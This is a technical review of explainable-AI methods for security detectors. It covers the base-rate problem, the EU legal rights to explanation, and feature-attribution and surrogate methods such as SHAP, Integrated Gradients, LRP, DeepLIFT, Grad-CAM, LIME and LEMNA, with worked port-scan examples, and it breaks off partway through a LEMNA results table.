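# Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection and Other Cyber Defence: Techniques, Evidence and Surveys

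## Security detectors and what it means to explain one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods give people reasons for a model's output or show how the model works. In computer security the model is usually a detector, a trained program that labels inputs such as network connections, apps or emails as benign or malicious. Many detectors are deep neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and they return a verdict without a reason. Security staff still have to act on that verdict. *SoK*, a 2022 review of explainable machine learning in security by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, counted 42 articles on the subject in Google Scholar for 2015 and more than 2,600 for 2021.

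### What a detector receives and returns

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a network or a single computer and raises alerts on suspected attacks. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to James Anderson's work in the early 1980s and the first functional system to Dorothy Denning in the mid-1980s. Many organisations send the alerts to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones to escalate and how to contain the attack. Other detectors look for malware (malicious programs), botnets (groups of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely) and spam, including phishing messages that try to trick people out of passwords or money. These detectors' inputs differ a good deal, as these invented samples show.

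| Task | Sample input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Flow record: TCP, destination port 22, 1.9 seconds, 14 packets sent, 11 received, 2,310 bytes sent, connection reset | Malicious, 0.93 |
| Malware detection | Android torch app: asks for permission to read and send text messages and to use the internet; calls the system functions that send a text and read the phone's identifier | Malicious, 0.97 |
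| Botnet detection | Domain name that an office computer looked up: xjqwrtzkvbnp.example | Malicious, 0.99 |
| Spam filtering | Message: "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the 1.99 fee today to avoid return." | Spam, 0.88 |

Some bots find their controller by looking up domain names that a program generates in bulk. Such names often look random, so a random-looking name is suspicious. Botnet detectors can also work from flow records, which summarize the packets that two endpoints exchanged but hold no message content.

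Before the model runs, other software turns the input into a list of numbers called features. A byte count can go in as it is, a permission becomes 1 or 0, and a message may become a count of each word. The model maps the list to a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. An explanation has to trace the score back to the features, and preferably to something an analyst would recognise in the original flow or app.

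### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Older security tools match signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or a rule like "more than ten failed logins from one address within a minute". An analyst can understand a match without XAI by reading the rule that fired. But a rule covers only what its author anticipated, and changing a single byte of a file changes its fingerprint. Zhang, Al Hamadi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security*, write that researchers turned from signatures and hand-written rules to machine learning because of the growing volume of data and the inventiveness of attackers.

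A learned detector gets its decision rule from data. In supervised classification, developers collect examples labelled "benign" or "malicious", and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model can then recognise variants that no signature covers, provided they resemble the attacks in the training data. It can also pick up a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in that dataset but has no connection with the attack. If all the attacks in a dataset came from one laboratory machine, the model could separate the two classes perfectly by that machine's address, but this rule would be useless outside the dataset.

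An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal traffic, it rebuilds normal flows well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the anomaly score. Such a detector may catch a new kind of attack, but it may also flag harmless changes, such as the first night of a new backup schedule. An explanation of a classifier's alert concerns what made the input look like known attacks, whereas for an anomaly detector the analyst needs to know how the input was unusual and what it was compared with.

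### Why accuracy misleads when attacks are rare

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day and 100 of them belong to attacks. A detector flags 99% of the attack flows and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. It therefore raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Yet its accuracy, the share of all flows it labels correctly, is 99%. A program that never raised an alert would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

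The share of alerts that are real is the detector's precision. If *p* is the fraction of flows that are attacks (the base rate), *d* the fraction of attacks that the detector flags and *f* the fraction of benign flows that it flags, then

precision = *d p* / (*d p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.0001, *d* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, precision is about 0.0098. On a test set with equal numbers of attack and benign flows, *p* is 0.5 and the same detector has a precision of 0.99. For half of its alerts on the working network to be real, *f* would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0001.

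Much of the practical interest in explanations comes from this arithmetic. At five minutes an alert, the 10,098 alerts in the example would take about 840 hours of work a day. Lowering *f* from 1% to 0.9% would save about 83 of those hours. Explanations that halved the time analysts need to judge each alert would save about 420, assuming the explanations were right and the analysts did not start dismissing real attacks.

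### Interpretable or post-hoc, local or global

People can make a detector understandable in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, whose own structure can serve as the explanation. Or they can train a black-box model, whose decision process is hard to follow, and then apply a post-hoc method. Post-hoc methods include scoring how much each feature contributed to a decision (feature attribution), extracting if-then rules from the detector, fitting a simple surrogate model that imitates it, and searching for a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision (a counterfactual explanation).

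Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why a particular flow raised an alert. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as which features it relies on across all traffic. Nadeem and colleagues note that an interpretable model provides both.

A small model may be easy to interpret when a large one of the same type is not. In a decision tree with 4,095 nodes, each internal node asks a yes-or-no question about one feature ("did the flow last less than two seconds?"), and the answers lead to a leaf that holds the verdict. If the tree is evenly balanced, each verdict depends on 11 questions, which an analyst can read in a minute. But the whole tree has 2,048 leaves, each representing a separate rule, and nobody can keep that many rules in mind or notice that two of them make little sense together. The tree is therefore interpretable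 locally but close to a black box globally. A developer who wanted to understand the whole tree would need a post-hoc method, perhaps a much smaller tree that imitates it. Reviews commonly sort models by type, classing decision trees as interpretable and random forests (many trees that vote) as not, which is a useful first guess but doesn't account for size.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights describe its behaviour globally and the individual products account for each decision. But some published datasets and studies replace the feature names with numbers. An analyst may then see that feature 17 added 2.1 to the score and feature 4 took away 0.8, without knowing whether feature 17 is a byte count or a port number. The analyst therefore cannot judge whether it is a sensible ground for an alert. Nadeem and colleagues count this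 as turning an interpretable model into a black box. Feature attribution would not help, because its output would also be a number beside "feature 17". A developer who has the list of feature names can read the same model without difficulty, so interpretability depends partly on the reader.

Researchers disagree about which approach suits security. Neupane and colleagues consider black-box models with post-hoc explanations more appropriate for intrusion detection. Nadeem and colleagues argue for models that are interpretable by design, having found cases where post-hoc explanations could lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. They also object to papers that call a neural network "interpretable" because a post-hoc method accompanies it.

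### Analysts, developers and attackers

Three parties may read an explanation, and Nadeem and colleagues organise their review around them under the names model user, model designer and adversary.

The user is typically an analyst judging an alert. An analyst who learns that the torch app's permission to send text messages weighed heavily in the verdict knows which part of the code to inspect first. Analysts are usually not experts in machine learning, so a chart that suits the model's developers may be of little use to them. Of the 75 studies the review classified, 58% aimed to support users, but only 14% tested their explanations with people.

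The developer wants to know whether the detector works for good reasons, so a pattern across many alerts matters more than a single alert. If the address of one laboratory machine keeps appearing among the most important features, the training data has a flaw, even if the test scores are good. Developers also have to check the explanation method itself, since a faulty one could hide such a flaw or suggest one that doesn't exist.

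An explanation that helps an analyst can also help an attacker. If it shows that a detector relies heavily on the permission to send texts, a malware author might drop that permission or achieve the same end another way. Attackers can also use explanations to work out how the model behaves, or tamper with the input to make the explanation misleading. Few other fields that use XAI have to assume a hostile reader. Nadeem and colleagues criticise security papers that offer explanations to analysts and developers without considering who else might obtain them.

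### Reasons for wanting explanations, and what EU law requires

Analysts commonly want explanations so they can check alerts before acting on them or passing them on. Developers want them to help find errors, including missed attacks. For example, Neupane and colleagues note that a detector may label a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw the defenders do not yet know about, as normal traffic. Finding out why is a first step towards repairing the detector.

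Papers often also give a legal reason for explanation, but they tend to state it too broadly. Zhang and colleagues say the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people's ability to understand the logic of algorithmic decisions that harm them, but they leave out the conditions. Nadeem and colleagues refer to a "right to explanation" in "the GDPR AI act", which confuses two separate laws, the GDPR and the AI Act.

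Article 22(1) of the GDPR covers only decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. For such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article contains the word "explanation", which comes from recital 71, part of the law's preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. It may be enough to state how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is in effect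 a counterfactual explanation. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that relies on trade secrecy must still hand the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Little of this applies to an ordinary intrusion detector. The right belongs to the person affected by the decision, not to the analyst who reads the alert. Blocking a connection from a rented server will seldom have a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. If an analyst weighs the alert before acting, the decision is normally not solely automated, though it may still count as such if the analyst merely approves every score. The rule is much more likely to cover a fraud detector that locks customers out of their bank accounts without any human check.

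The other law is the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. A person may ask the organisation using a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but unlike under the GDPR right, it need not be solely automated. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, which AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets to mean that the GDPR right takes precedence.

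Most security detectors fall outside Annex III. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components, but *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. On that basis, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance lists a system that monitors an electricity grid's network traffic for intrusions and malware as out of scope. Article 86 excludes the whole infrastructure entry in any case. Software that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats is a less certain case, because Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers, and the examples in the Commission's *Employment* guidance do not settle it. Both sets of examples accompany draft guidelines of May 2026, which *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as influential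 with regulators though not strictly binding.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect until December 2027. The GDPR may also change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported in October 2026 that amendments were going into negotiation between the EU institutions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, found that the member states' compromise text had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22 of the GDPR.

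## Feature attribution: scoring each input's share in an alert

A feature attribution for a detector *f* and an input *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ), in which φᵢ is feature *i*'s contribution to the score. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, use this definition, and read a positive number as evidence for the verdict and a negative one as evidence against it. Many methods are also additive. Their numbers sum to the difference between the detector's score for the input and its score for a reference input *x*′, the baseline:

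φ₁ + … + φₙ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

In a port scan, an attacker tries many ports on a computer to find out which services accept connections, and most attempts get no answer. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model's verdict on a scan deserves trust if the explanation points to many short connections with few successful logins. Suppose a simpler detector uses only two features, the connection rate and the share of attempts that go unanswered, and that the baseline is a quiet office computer.

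| Connection rate | Unanswered share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.05 |
| Raised | Baseline | 0.35 |
| Baseline | Raised | 0.25 |
| Raised | Raised | 0.95 |

The rate alone adds 0.30 and the unanswered share alone adds 0.20. Together they add 0.90, so 0.40 comes from the combination, and an additive method has to divide that amount between the two inputs somehow.

### Shapley values

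In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In feature attribution, the players are the features, and the payoff *v*(*S*) of a set of features *S* is the detector's score when those features have their real values and all others are at baseline. Switching the features from baseline to real value one at a time shows how much each one adds to the score, but that amount depends on the order in which they are switched.

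| Order | Added by rate | Added by unanswered share |
|---|---|---|
| Rate first | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Unanswered share first | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders. The two values sum to 0.90, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.95. For *n* features there are *n*! orders, and grouping them by the set *S* of features that come before feature *i* gives

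φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* precede *i*.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values must sum to the total, interchangeable features must get equal values, a feature that never changes the score must get zero, and if one payoff is the sum of two others, its values must be the sums of theirs. In the port-scan example, these conditions give the answer without averaging. The rise in the score has three parts, with 0.30 appearing whenever the rate is raised, 0.20 whenever the unanswered share is raised, and 0.40 only when both are. The unanswered share has no effect on the 0.30, so the rate gets all of it. Likewise, the unanswered share gets all of the 0.20. The features are interchangeable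 in the 0.40, so each gets half. The totals are 0.50 for the rate and 0.40 for the unanswered share. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the general proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It works the same way, because any table of scores breaks into parts of this kind.

Shapley values also depend on the unit of the detector's output. Many detectors compute log-odds internally and convert them to a probability at the end. On the log-odds scale, the same alert has Shapley values of about 3.18 and 2.70, which an analyst should not mistake for probabilities.

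### How SHAP estimates them

The formula needs a score for every set of features, and 40 features have about 1.1 trillion sets. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods for estimating the values at a reasonable cost. Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, needs only the detector's outputs. It samples sets of features, obtains a score for each and fits the linear formula

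*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ,

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* has its real value and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises squared error, and a set with *s* features present gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [*C*(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)],

where *C*(*n*, *s*) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the formula must match the detector exactly on those two. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the fit uses all the sets, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

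For the port scan, the exact matches require φ₀ = 0.05 and two coefficients that sum to 0.90. The two remaining scores would fit best with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.20, which sum to only 0.50. Both scores have the same weight, so least squares splits the missing 0.40 equally, adding 0.20 to each coefficient, and gives 0.50 and 0.40 again. With sampled sets, the result is an estimate that can vary between runs. LIME, a surrogate method that also returns a list of scores, fits a similar formula with different weights, and its scores are generally not Shapley values.

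*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes Tree SHAP, a faster way to compute exact Shapley values for tree ensembles. When a split tests an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. The values are exact only under this treatment of absent features. As the algorithm descends the tree, it tracks the proportion of feature sets of each size that would reach each leaf, because Shapley weights depend on set size. For *n* features and *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, this reduces the computation from the order of *T L* 2ⁿ to *T L D*². Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

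### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Attribution for a neural network can also use gradients, the slopes of the network's output with respect to each input, which standard software can compute. The simplest method, the saliency map, uses each gradient as that input's attribution: φᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ. It requires a single backward pass through the network.

Let *r* and *u* stand for the rate and the unanswered share, scaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 the value in the alert. One function that fits all four scores is

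*f* = 0.05 + 0.30*r* + 0.20*u* + 0.40*ru*.

Its slopes at the alert are 0.70 and 0.60. They sum to 1.30 rather than 0.90 because a slope measures the effect of a small change near the alert, not the full change from the baseline. The method fails more seriously when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the method attributes none of the score to the only feature, even though that feature produced all of it. The same would happen at 200 connections a second if a detector's score for a scan had already reached its maximum at 100.

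Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance each feature travels:

φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

In the flat example, the average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the feature gets its full credit of 1. The values always sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). By the chain rule, the terms inside the integrals add up to the rate at which the score changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. A computer approximates the integrals with 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

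For the port-scan function, Integrated Gradients gives 0.50 and 0.40, the same as the Shapley values. This agreement depends on how the detector behaves between the four corners. If the last term were 0.40*r*²*u*, the four corner scores and the Shapley values would stay the same, but Integrated Gradients would give about 0.57 and 0.33.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four replacements. Each result holds within a defined class of methods that use a baseline, and none establishes which baseline a developer should use.

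### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require every layer to hold the same total relevance:

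*f*(*x*) = Σ *R* (last hidden layer) = … = Σ *R* (inputs).

A neuron *k* with relevance *R*ₖ shares it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and its connection to *k* has weight *w*ᵢₖ, it receives

*R*ₖ × *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ / Σₕ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ.

If three neurons contributed 6, 4 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 0.90, they receive relevance scores of 0.60, 0.40 and −0.10. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel: with contributions of 6 and −5.9, the same 0.90 would be split into 54 and −53.1. A common variant therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, but the scores then no longer sum exactly to the neuron's relevance.

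Conservation does not guarantee a sensible explanation, so the choice of sharing rule matters at least as much as the conserved total. Bach and colleagues show that a rule can conserve the total while giving every input the same sign as the output, even when some inputs clearly count against the verdict.

DeepLIFT conserves a different quantity. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on a baseline as well as on the input, record how far each neuron's activation differs between the two, and require the contributions to sum to the difference in output:

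Σ *C*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

DeepLIFT computes a multiplier for each connection by dividing the contribution by the change in the neuron's input. Multipliers combine through the layers much as slopes do, so one backward pass is enough. In the flat example, the input changes by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the contribution is 1, as with Integrated Gradients. But Sundararajan and colleagues show that both LRP and DeepLIFT can return different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so a security team could retrain a detector and see different explanations even when the scores are identical.

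The inventors of these methods disagree about how to divide credit when a score is the smaller of two signals. If the signals are 1 and 3 against a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's basic rule credit only the signal with value 1, whereas Shapley values give each signal half. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to credit only one signal when both are relevant, and they added a second rule to DeepLIFT that comes closer to the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". For an alert that needs both signs of an attack, the equal split seems more useful, because removing either signal would bring the score to zero.

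### Grad-CAM for files read as images

Some malware detectors treat each byte of a file as the brightness of one pixel and classify the resulting picture with a convolutional network, the type of network commonly used for photographs. Such a network produces a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that uses the maps of the final convolutional layer to show which regions supported a verdict. If *A*ᵏ is map *k* and the maps have *Z* positions, the method computes

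αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*f*/∂*A*ᵏ (summed over positions), and heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ).

The weight αₖ is the average slope of the score with respect to map *k*. The maximum removes negative values, so the heatmap shows only evidence for the verdict. The heatmap's values do not sum to the score or to any difference in it. Sarpong and Commey add that the averaging can produce heatmaps that misrepresent the prediction. If raising a map's values in one region would increase the score but raising them in another would lower it, the slopes can cancel, leaving the map out of the heatmap even though both regions mattered.

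A bright region is also harder to interpret in a picture of a file than in a photograph, because its pixels come from separate parts of the file. If a file of 65,536 bytes fills a picture 256 pixels wide and the final maps have 8 × 8 positions, one bright cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. These correspond to 32 separate runs of 32 bytes, scattered over nearly 8,000 bytes of the file. An analyst still has to find out which of those runs, if any, contains the malicious code.

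### Choosing the baseline

A quiet office computer is only one possible baseline for the port scan. A monitoring server routinely contacts many machines, so its connection rate may already be as high as the one in the alert. Another computer might have an outdated address list that makes most of its connection attempts fail. The same four detector scores give the following Shapley values.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Rate | Unanswered share | Sum |
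|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet office computer | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Monitoring server | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Computer with outdated addresses | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Half office computers, half monitoring servers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When the baseline mixes office computers and monitoring servers, the unanswered share becomes the top feature once servers make up more than one seventh of the examples, even though the detector and the alert are unchanged. Sarpong and Commey argue that such differences are not errors, because each baseline corresponds to a different question, and they fault studies that do not report which baseline they chose. They also cite work in which Integrated Gradients gave most features a different sign with a zero baseline than with an average baseline.

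Zero is a common default baseline but a poor one for network flows. Developers usually encode the protocol as a set of 0-or-1 features, exactly one of which is 1, so an input of all zeros is a flow with no protocol. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues prove that two detectors can agree on every flow that obeys the protocol rules and still receive different attributions, if the method also queries flows that break them. They instead use benign flows as the background for SHAP, and a training example with a score near the alert threshold as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. A benign baseline helps show how a flow differs from normal traffic, and a near-threshold one shows what pushed the score above the threshold. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that a valid baseline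 does not make every point on the path from it to the explained flow valid. For example, the straight line from a UDP flow to a TCP flow passes through inputs that are half of each.

When features depend on each other, developers must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The marginal approach fills in absent values from other examples without regard to the features that are present. The conditional approach uses only values that plausibly occur with the present features. If raised rates almost always came with raised unanswered shares, the conditional scores for the rate alone and the unanswered share alone would both be close to 0.95. With a starting average score of 0.05, each feature would then get an attribution of about 0.45.

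Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP normally treats features as independent, which makes it marginal. Sarpong and Commey report a dispute over which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the marginal version because the conditional one confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the marginal version tests the model on inputs that never occur. The marginal version has an important advantage for a developer looking for spurious features, because the conditional one can credit a feature that the detector ignores if that feature is correlated with one the detector uses.

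### Feature selection, importance scores and attention weights

Attribution measures how a trained detector used its inputs, which is a different task from feature selection, or choosing which inputs the detector should have. If two features are exact copies, a selector can drop one without losing information, but an attribution may correctly give both a high value because the detector uses both. Developers can still use attributions to guide selection. El-Mahmoud and colleagues ranked features by average absolute SHAP value and removed 85.3% of the inputs, with a median loss of 0.68 percentage points in F1, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks caught. But Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that Shapley's conditions do not guarantee a good subset of features.

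Tree software usually also reports built-in importance scores, which are global, and the common ones can be misleading even as global measures. Lundberg and colleagues compare two small trees that predict a disease risk from fever and cough. In the first tree, the risk is 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The second adds 10 whenever there is a cough, so cough matters more, and the tree tests it first. But cough's share of the "gain", the total reduction in error from splits on a feature, falls from 67% to 44%. For a patient with both symptoms, cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. Split counts have the same flaw as gain. The average absolute SHAP value is a global score that avoids this flaw, as is the increase in error when a feature's values are shuffled. Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the first tree's 60-point rise, from an average risk of 20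 to 80, between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives.

Attention weights are a more disputed form of attribution. A detector that reads a sequence, such as the words of an email or the events in a log, may combine the items through weighted averages. The network computes new weights for each input, and they can be read as each item's share in the prediction. Critics, whose case Sarpong and Commey summarise, found that very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so any one set of weights is not the only possible explanation of that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that an explanation need not be unique. They treat attention as one plausible account of the model's behaviour and propose tests of whether it is plausible for a given model.

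The critics' finding shows that attention is not the only possible explanation, but it does not show that the weights are irrelevant. Another weakness of the weights as attributions is that they have no sign. The word "unsubscribe" could have a large weight in an email because it lowered the spam score. A developer who wants to rely on attention should at least remove the highly weighted items and check whether the score changes as expected.

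### Why an attribution is neither a cause nor a remedy

In the port-scan example, the attack caused the high connection rate, which then raised the score. The attribution covers only the second step. An authorised scan by the company's own staff could produce the same features and the same values of 0.50 and 0.40. Likewise, a large value for a spurious feature, such as the laboratory machine's address, correctly describes the detector but gives no useful information about the attack. Sarpong and Commey note that published applied papers nevertheless claim that a feature "caused" a prediction, or that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution.

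Subtracting an attribution from the score does not show what would clear an alert either. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.5. With the unanswered share at baseline, the detector's score is 0.35, which would clear the alert, but subtracting that feature's attribution of 0.40 from 0.95 gives 0.55, which would not. Subtraction can also overstate a feature's effect. If a detector returned 0.95 when either feature was raised, each would have a Shapley value of 0.45, yet returning one of them to baseline would leave the score at 0.95. The only way to find out what a change would do is to make it and run the detector again.

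## Surrogate models and extracted rules

To build a surrogate, a developer gives the detector many inputs, records its scores or verdicts, and trains a small model to reproduce them. The training does not use the true labels, so if the detector calls a harmless backup an attack, a good surrogate does too. People then read the surrogate instead of the detector, which is safe only to the extent that the two match. A local surrogate imitates the detector on inputs close to a chosen one, and a global surrogate imitates it across all the traffic or files of interest.

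### LIME: a linear model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works with any classifier. For a spam filter's verdict on an email, it takes these steps:

1. Represent the email as a list of its words, each marked 1 for present.
2. Make several thousand altered copies by deleting random sets of words.
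3. Query the filter for the spam score of each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few words to the weighted scores, and show its coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation of input *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ πₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*), with πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros, *f* is the detector and *D* is a distance. The width σ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. Ω penalises complexity, and in the standard version it limits the explanation to at most *K* features. Finding the best *K* features exactly is intractable, so LIME chooses them with a lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to zero, and then fits the final coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction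 of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

The result depends on σ. If LIME queries every combination of raised and baseline features in the port-scan example equally often, its coefficients are as follows.

| Weight of the alert, of copies with one feature at baseline, and of the copy with both | Rate | Unanswered share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
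| 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

With equal weights, the coefficients happen to match the SHAP values for this alert. As σ shrinks, they approach 0.70 and 0.60, the drops in score when each feature alone returns to baseline. Every row is correct, but an analyst who sees only the coefficients can't tell which neighbourhood they describe. Choosing the copies at random adds more uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

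To test the method, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words per product review, so they knew which words an explanation should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. It also revealed that another classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" with 94% accuracy, relied partly on a spurious feature, the word "Posting". That word is part of the message header and appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

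A linear model cannot closely approximate a detector whose output is strongly nonlinear near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases no faithful linear explanation may exist. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured this problem on five datasets. As the neural networks being explained grew more complex, LIME's linear surrogate reproduced much less of the variation in their scores, while a surrogate made of trees with gradual splits still reproduced it well.

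### LEMNA: a local surrogate for security

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, objected to two of LIME's assumptions: that the detector is roughly linear near the input, and that features act independently. Their surrogate replaces the single linear model with a mixture of *K* of them:

*y* = Σₖ πₖ(βₖ*x* + εₖ),

where πₖ is the weight of component *k*, βₖ its coefficients and εₖ its error. Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the connection rate goes from 0 to 100 a second, then stays at 1 up to 200. The best single line through evenly spread samples has the same slope everywhere and is wrong by 0.25 at rates of 0, 100 and 200. Two lines, one rising and one flat, fit exactly. LEMNA finds its lines by alternately assigning samples to components and refitting each component. It then takes its explanation from the component that best fits the area around the input.

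For dependent features, LEMNA adds a constraint known as the fused lasso, which limits the differences between the coefficients of neighbouring features:

Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ *S*.

This suits machine code, where one instruction often spans several bytes. For example, the bytes 83 ec 1c together reserve memory at the start of a function. A regression that treats them as independent may assign importance to only one of them, whereas a small *S* pulls their coefficients together so that they appear as a group. In a list of app permissions, where the order is arbitrary, the same constraint would tie unrelated features together. Guo and colleagues set *S* to 0.0001 for machine code and to 10,000 for PDF features, which almost removes the constraint.

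LEMNA was tested on two kinds of detector. The first was a recurrent neural network that reads up to 200 bytes of a program and marks where functions begin, an early step in analysing software without its source code. A separate network was trained for each of four compiler settings, from O0 (no optimisation) to O3 (the most). The second was a malware classifier with 135 features per file, built from 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign PDFs. The table gives the root mean square error between each detector's scores and the surrogate's.

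| Detector | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Function start, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 |
| Function start, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 |
| Function start, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 |
| Function start, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 |

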